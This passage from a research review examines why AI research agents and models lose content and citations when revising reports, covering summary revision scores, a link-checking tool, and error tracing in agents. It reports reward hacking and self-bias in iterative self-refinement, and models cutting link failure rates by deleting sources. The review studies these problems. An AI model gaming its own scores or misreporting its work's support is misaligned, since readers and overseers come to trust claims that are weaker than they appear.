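When two answers disagree, the reviser receives the question and the document's answer. Its prompt limits additions and deletions to those needed to make the summary consistent. If a summary falls short on both scores, the system prompts for missing content first.

The table shows the scores before and after revision for all summaries in five sets.

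| Source documents | Coverage before | Coverage after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| CNN news | 0.632 | 0.737 | 0.757 | 0.807 |
| Daily Mail news | 0.644 | 0.701 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.778 | 0.732 |
| Medical papers from PubMed | 0.535 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.796 |

Coverage rose in all five sets, and consistency rose or stayed about the same in four. These results are much better than those of most unaided revisions. The model had access to the document and to precise feedback on what was wrong.

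The arXiv summaries are the exception, because their consistency fell as coverage rose. Among arXiv summaries that started with low coverage, coverage rose much more, from 0.366 to 0.604, and consistency fell slightly less, from 0.748 to 0.708. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the two. This is plausible because each added statement could be wrong, but under a simple trade-off, consistency should have fallen more where coverage rose more.

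In all five sets, the consistency of summaries that started with low scores rose by 28% to 47% of its initial value. Some of that gain is probably due to chance, because the researchers selected these summaries for their low scores.

The feedback and the final score come from the same kind of measure, so Huang and colleagues' objection to Self-Refine applies here too. The evidence would be stronger if human readers independently checked the revised summaries.

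The similarity score can also miss serious errors. The method used for the table measures how many words two answers share. If a document gives a date as "10 March 2019" and the summary gives it as "10 March 2018", two of the three words match, so the similarity is 0.67 and the pair passes even though the year is wrong. Across seven datasets, the rank correlation between this version of the consistency score and human ratings ranged from 0.12 for government reports to 0.80 for patents.

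*LongSumEval* doesn't test whether revision preserves citations, because its summaries contain none. It also checks each summary against one known document. But a research report may draw on dozens of pages, and a reviser would first have to work out which page to compare with each claim.

### Repairing invented web addresses

Before anyone can compare a claim with its cited page, the page has to exist. Rao and colleagues released a small program called urlhealth that checks this. It requests each web address and, if the server reports that the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine. It then assigns one of four labels:

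- live, if the page opens;
- dead, if the page is missing but an old copy exists;
- likely hallucinated, if the page is missing and no old copy exists;
- unknown, if the server blocks the request, takes too long or returns another error.

Rao and colleagues gave this program to three models answering 435 questions from ExpertQA, a collection written by experts in 32 fields. The models could check their addresses, replace the bad ones and check again. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this while writing their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an answer first and checked it in a separate step, which is closer to a revision pass.

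The table's first two columns show the share of addresses that did not open. The last two show how many addresses each model cited per question, first in the researchers' main ExpertQA experiment and then with the program.

| Model | Failed before | Failed after | Unknown after | Addresses in the main experiment | Addresses with urlhealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 46.4 | 11.1 |
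| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 28.3 | 18.4 |

Failure rates fell sharply for all three models, by far too much to be due to chance. The exact rates after correction are less certain. For GPT-5.1, the paper gives an overall failure rate of 0.6%, but its detailed results label 0.6% of addresses as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, for a total of 2.4%. The detailed percentages may include addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. Even 2.4% would be a large improvement on 16.0%.

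Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unknown addresses in a real browser engine and found that 11% were dead. If that rate applies to each model, it adds about 2 percentage points to the failure rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude and about 1 point to Gemini's. The claim that all three models ended below 1% therefore covers only the failures the program could confirm.

GPT-5.1 cited about three-quarters fewer links per question with the program than in the main experiment, and Claude cited about a third fewer. The two experiments used different instructions and numbers of questions, so the program may not have caused the whole drop. But a model can lower its failure rate by deleting a bad link instead of finding a better one, and Rao and colleagues did not measure how many claims had no source after the correction.

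The program is also not enough if the model doesn't act on the results. In an early test, the small model GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still failed.

urlhealth tests only whether a page exists. A model could replace a dead link with a working page that says nothing about the claim, and the failure rate would improve. That could even make the problem harder to notice, because a reader can recognise a dead link immediately but has to read a working page to find out that it doesn't support the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' test, pages that opened often failed to support the specific facts.

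### Tracing a citation error to its origin

Hirsch and colleagues trace each error in a final report back through the components of the research agent that wrote it, because checking the report alone can reveal an unsupported sentence but not how it got there. They first check whether the cited sources support each sentence that needs a citation. For this they use the pages saved in the agent's log, which avoids errors from blocked or changed pages.

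For each sentence that fails, an LLM judge examines the component that wrote it, testing for the four mistakes described earlier:

1. It collects every passage in the component's input that supports the sentence. If those passages don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the component relied on uncited input.
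3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the component dropped them.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If those passages aren't enough, the sentence has lost some of its necessary sources.
5. If the sentence passes all these tests, the judge moves back to the component that produced the supporting passages and repeats the procedure.

The search ends when it finds an error or reaches an original web page. In a sample check, the judge and human annotators agreed on the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences.

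This procedure explains an apparent contradiction in the results for AI-Q, Nvidia's research agent. Its researcher component reads search results and writes notes, and Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences they sampled from those notes. The orchestrator, which assembles the report, made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, yet 84.7% of the final errors were traced to it and only 14.8% to the researcher.

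Part of the reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the final report. The tracing also works backward and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and gives it a citation, and the orchestrator then copies the figure without the citation, the tracing attributes the error to the orchestrator and never reaches the researcher. The percentages therefore show which component made the last mistake, which isn't always where the problem began.

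The tracing can also reveal mistakes that have little to do with the text. In MS-Agent, another open-source system, the final report sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes instead of web pages, so a reader couldn't use those citations even if the sentences were accurate.

### Two small changes to a research agent

Hirsch and colleagues used these findings to make two separate changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researcher's notes with short extracts from the pages the notes cited. Only 3.8% of those extracts had mistakes, so the orchestrator would read more reliable material. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

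They compared the results on 50 questions using two measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite, so it resembles groundedness in Mr Dre. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their sentences. The table also shows a general score for report quality, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Version | Quality | Citation recall | Citation precision |
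|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| With page extracts | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| With the added instruction | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 points and citation precision by 3 to 7, while quality stayed about the same. But the gains are uncertain, because with standard errors this large, a 5-point difference between versions tested on separate questions could easily be due to chance. These versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more precise, but Hirsch and colleagues report no such test.

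In a second trace, run after the instruction was added, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, while the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The researcher's share may have risen even if the researcher got no worse, because its mistakes form a larger share of the total when the orchestrator makes fewer. The tracing can also find some researcher mistakes that the orchestrator's errors had hidden.

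Citation mistakes fell from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's errors, so hallucinations rose from 30% to 40%. Combining these shares with the recall scores suggests that, for every 100 sentences that needed a citation, citation mistakes fell from about 21 to 14 while hallucinations stayed at about 9. This estimate is rough because the original shares came from only 20 questions. It suggests that the instruction made the orchestrator handle citations more carefully but did not stop it from adding claims that its input didn't support.

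Both changes affect how AI-Q first writes a report, although its orchestrator also edits the report before finishing. Hirsch and colleagues didn't measure the editing step separately or test the changes on a report that a user had sent back for revision. Tracing errors through successive drafts would show whether a citation was lost in writing the first draft or in a later revision.

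## Explanations for the losses and how well the tests support them

Chen and colleagues write that the causes of the damage in Mr Dre "are not yet fully understood." Researchers have proposed or implied at least six explanations, which are hard to separate because the experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Whose text the model revises | Sources at hand | Task | What the score measures |
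|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction (Huang and colleagues) | Its own answer | None | Find problems and answer again | Correct answers |
| Rewriting chains (Mohamed and colleagues) | Someone else's text, then its own versions | None | Translate or rephrase | Facts that the original supports |
| DELEGATE-52 (Laban and colleagues) | Someone else's document, then its own versions | The document and irrelevant files | Make an edit, then undo it | Surviving content |
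| Mr Dre (Chen and colleagues) | Its own report | Web search | Reflect, add an item or change the format | Required content, support from cited pages |
| Mr Dre with a separate reviser | Another agent's report | Web search | Add an item or change the format | The same |
| Edinburgh test (Sabharwal and colleagues) | Its own report | Web search | Reflect or follow research guidance | Experts' criteria |

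Models lost content in DELEGATE-52 and in the rewriting chains from texts that people had written, so the way a model treats its own writing can't be the only cause of the losses.

### Writing the whole document again

If a model writes every sentence again, it can lose any fact or citation while copying. This predicts losses far from the passage the user asked about, more losses over more passes, and almost none in text that a program copies.

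The results fit the first two predictions. Agents in Mr Dre dropped material unrelated to the request, and three separate requests left reports less complete than one combined request. In the Edinburgh test, the models that reused more of their earlier wording and sources lost fewer criteria. But neither study tested the third prediction by having a program insert the edits and leave the rest of the file unchanged. The agents were observed rewriting their reports, but the claim that this causes most of the losses is an inference.

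The rewriting chains mostly lost facts, whereas the Edinburgh agents that got no guidance gained about as many criteria as they lost. This may be because an agent that repeats its research can find something new, while copying can only lose content.

Rewriting also doesn't explain why the damage depends on the request. Agents in Mr Dre returned a complete new report every time, yet a request for one missing item damaged the content far more than self-reflection did.

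Chen and colleagues suspect more aggressive editing, but another possible reason is that a specific request narrows the research. LangChain's agent plans new searches for each revision. If the plan concerns one missing item, the agent may collect a lot about that item and little about the rest of the question. Self-reflection names no item, and a request for four items covers more of the question, which would explain why both did less damage than a request for one. Researchers could check the agent's logs to see whether its searches became narrower, but neither study reports such an analysis.

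### Revising without the earlier pages

A model revising a report may have the old version but not the web pages behind it. The revision prompt in the Edinburgh test doesn't include those pages, and neither do the inputs that Chen and colleagues describe, though commercial agents may store some internally. Without the pages, a model can't check whether new wording still matches the source.

This explanation predicts that claims will stop matching their sources even where the content survives. The separate reviser in Mr Dre, which had never seen the original pages, fits this prediction. After content requests, it preserved more content than the original agents did but caused the largest falls in citation faithfulness. Sonar's results after content requests on ResearchRubrics also fit, because the number of cited claims stayed about the same while the number with support fell by a third.

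The explanation fits the other agents less well. After content requests, faithfulness fell much less for LangChain and DR Tulu than for OpenAI and Sonar. If all four lacked the earlier pages, something else must account for the difference.

Missing pages also can't explain the lost citations, because a model only has to copy the address from the old report to keep a link. Sonar had access to all its addresses during self-reflection and still returned most of its reports without any links.

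No experiment has isolated the effect of giving the agent the saved pages. The revised summaries in *LongSumEval* mostly improved when the model had the source document, but the model also received precise feedback about its errors. A direct test would be to give an agent the same reports and requests twice, once with the saved pages and once without. If having the pages helps, new and reworded claims should be better supported when the agent has them, while claims copied word for word should be equally well supported in both cases.

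### Not knowing which claims are weak

A model that can't tell a weak claim from a sound one may leave the weak one in place and rewrite the sound one. Tyen and colleagues found that models often failed to locate the first mistake in solutions to reasoning puzzles. The evidence is less direct for reports with citations.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs it, on 100 research tasks. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each run ended with the agent reviewing its own report. A judging agent then searched the reports, code and logs for 45 kinds of failure that human experts had identified in earlier runs. Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check their output against their findings and revise it when the two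 disagree.

The judging agent agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect), but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the labels for failures of reflection and adaptation, which matter most for this conclusion. They attribute the problem to the models rather than the software because the same failures recurred in all eight combinations. However, no model ran in more than one harness, so this is hard to establish. The labels also record only the type of failure, not how many claims or citations a review added or removed.

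The Edinburgh results allow a closer test of whether agents improve little because they can't find their weak points. If that is the reason, guidance should help them add missing material, and it did.

But if agents also lose sound material because they mistake it for weak material, guidance should reduce those losses, and it hardly did. In Mr Dre, naming a missing item was even associated with a much higher break rate. Poor diagnosis therefore better explains why unaided revision brings few gains than why revision destroys content.

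### Revising toward a good impression

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises a score without improving what the score should measure. A model that revises by its own judgement could do this by producing text that it rates higher but that is no better.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 personal essays from university applications. One copy of a model judged each essay, giving comments and a mark from 1 to 10, and another copy used the comments to rewrite it. They repeated this five times. Three human raters marked each version by the same scoring guide. A second copy of the judge marked the versions separately, without seeing the earlier exchange.

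With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop scored the rewritten essays much higher than the human raters did, and the human scores fell for the last version. The human scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, they levelled off after one rewrite or fell toward the end. With GPT-4, the gap between the judge and the human raters was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later versions.

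Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share weaknesses because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, since the judge outside the loop was also the same model and its marks stayed close to the human ones. Their shared history seems to matter too. With GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they were given different numbers. However, 23 essays per condition are too few to rule out a gap in the second case.

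Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work. They define self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its output and the true score:

bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true score)

Six models drafted, criticised and refined their work for up to ten rounds in translation, maths and writing with required words. In the translation task, every minor error cost 1 point and every major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. A graduate student marked 50 Yoruba-to-English examples for three of the models, which gave these values for bias:

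| Model | First translation | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human marks did not measurably improve for any of the three. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats had developed it. Two refinements changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated" but kept the mistake. GPT-4 raised the mark it gave itself from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human mark stayed at −11.

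Some of this growth in bias would occur even if models had no preference for their own text. In this procedure, a model keeps a new version only if it gives that version a higher mark. If all versions are equally good and the marks contain random errors, the model will tend to keep the version whose mark is most inflated by error, so its self-assessment will still be misleading. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest-marked of 11 equally good versions would score about 6 points too high on average, which is close to GPT-4's increase of 6.5.

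For research reports, this explanation predicts that revision improves presentation but weakens evidence. Sonar and OpenAI's agent both fit this pattern after self-reflection. The OpenAI agent's presentation scores rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points, while its coverage and both citation scores fell. After content requests, however, its presentation scores fell by about 5 points, and all its other scores fell too. In the Edinburgh test, average presentation scores also fell after self-reflection, by 1.3 to 4.9 points depending on the model.

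Xu and colleagues found that accurate outside feedback reduced self-bias. The content requests in Mr Dre were specific and came from outside the agent, yet they caused the largest losses of content. Researchers have measured score-seeking in essays and self-bias in translations, but the claim that either damages cited reports is only an inference. Having agents rate their own drafts and revisions would test this inference, but neither Mr Dre nor the Edinburgh test included such ratings.

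### Training on single reports

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers optimise research agents for searching and reasoning over many steps, which makes the agents good at those tasks but not at local editing. They offer this conjecture as the reason for trying a separate reviser. The reviser had a lower break rate, but this can't confirm the conjecture because the reviser differed from the agents in more than its training.

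Their main results give a rough test of whether training on single reports caused the damage. Tongyi and DR Tulu had special training for research reports, while LangChain's agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model. If that training were the cause, LangChain's agent should have done better than the other two, but after content requests it had the highest break rate of all five agents. However, the agents ran in different software, which could hide an effect of training.

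Sabharwal and colleagues instead attribute the losses to the software, because current agents plan, search and write a report in one sequence and have no built-in way to preserve earlier content. But they ran all three models in the same software, and DeepSeek lost a far smaller share of its satisfied criteria in the second guided revision than GPT-4.1 did. The model clearly matters too, although the difference could reflect DeepSeek's general ability or its longer reports rather than any training in revision.

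Developers could add examples of careful revision to the training data if training causes the losses, or provide an editing tool, without any new training, if the software does. A developer could separate the two explanations by training two copies of one model, one on first drafts only and the other on drafts and revisions, then running each with and without an editing tool. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sabharwal and colleagues did this.

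### Differences between two drafts of the same report

An agent that answers the same question twice will write two different reports. If a revision is partly a new attempt at the question, it will drop some facts and add others by chance.

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, measured this variation by giving Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. They listed the named entities in each report, such as organisations and products, along with the web addresses it cited. For each pair of reports A and B, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in the two lists combined:

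J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The median Jaccard similarity (J) was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for addresses. If two lists are equally long, the share of one that also appears in the other is 2J/(1 + J), so a second report would repeat about a fifth of the first report's entities and only one or two of its roughly 79 addresses.

These figures come from one agent answering one question, and two web addresses count as different even if both pages support the same claim. Agreement was highest for small groups of well-known names, such as countries involved in cyber conflict, and close to zero for software products. Checklists for research reports mostly cover central points, which should recur more often than a randomly chosen product name.

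In the Edinburgh results, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its cited addresses in the second guided revision, while two separate attempts by Google's agent shared only about 2%. If separate attempts by LangChain's agent differ as much, its revisions drew heavily on the old report rather than starting over.

Much of the variation seems to come from searching. *DR Tulu* (2025), the technical paper on one of the agents in Mr Dre, reports that the same search query returned noticeably different results even within a short interval, and that the results differed more after a week. *TaxoBench* (2026) reran every model three times on a task of organising research papers. Scores hardly varied when the models received a fixed set of papers, but varied more when they had to find the papers themselves.

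### Equal gains and losses

Chance makes a specific prediction. Let pᵢ be the probability that a fresh report satisfies criterion i. For two separate reports on the same question,

expected losses = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

expected gains = Σ (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ

The two sums are equal, so chance alone produces losses but no average change in the number of satisfied criteria.

Suppose a checklist has 40 criteria. The agent always satisfies 14 of them, never satisfies another 14, and satisfies each of the other 12 half the time, so its reports satisfy 20 on average. A second report written from scratch would typically lose 3 of these and gain 3 others, so the loss and gain rates would both be 15% without any revision. GPT-4.1's results after self-reflection in the Edinburgh test were almost identical, with a gain rate of 15.6% and a loss rate of 14.7%.

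DeepSeek's almost equal gains and losses also fit. GPT-4.1-mini's 174 gains and 112 losses fit less well. If each change were an independent coin toss, a split this uneven would occur about once in 4,000 tries. But criteria in the same report tend to change together. GPT-4.1's four reports on user experience design, for example, gained one criterion and lost 12, which a single bad report could explain. The probability of GPT-4.1-mini's split is therefore higher than one in 4,000, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

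Chance could also explain why the Edinburgh agents lost criteria at about the same rate with and without guidance in their first revisions. In that case, guidance would add new material while random losses continued at the same rate.

Random exchange of content can't so easily explain the results in Mr Dre, because most of the falls in average coverage there were statistically significant. Citation faithfulness, averaged over the three kinds of request, also fell for all four agents with citations on all three question collections. If each of those 12 changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the chance of 12 falls would be 1 in 4,096. Something about these revisions made the reports worse on average, in addition to any random exchange of content.

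### The missing control

Neither Mr Dre nor the Edinburgh test measured how much content an agent would "lose" if it answered the same question again without seeing its first report or any comments. Researchers could measure this by scoring the new report as if it were a revision. In Mr Dre's main experiment, this would have added one run per question to the four already needed for the draft and three revisions.

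If a real revision loses as much content as this fresh report, seeing the old report did not help the agent preserve its content. If the revision loses less, the agent kept some content that a fresh attempt would have dropped. If it loses more, the revision request probably caused some of the loss. A break rate of 30% is consistent with all three outcomes.

*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, includes a comparison of this kind. Its researchers ran four agents three times on the same simulated problems and counted how many problems each agent gained and lost between runs. The overall share of solved problems stayed about the same, but some individual results changed. For cited reports, the same count would have to cover claims and citations as well as required content.

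In a second control, the agent would receive its report with an instruction to return it unchanged. Any loss would then come from copying, because the agent would have no reason to search again or improve anything. In a third, the judge would score a careful paraphrase of the first draft, to show how often new wording alone makes a criterion look broken. Scoring the identical text twice would not be enough, because Chen and colleagues set their judge's temperature to zero, which should make it repeat most of its verdicts.
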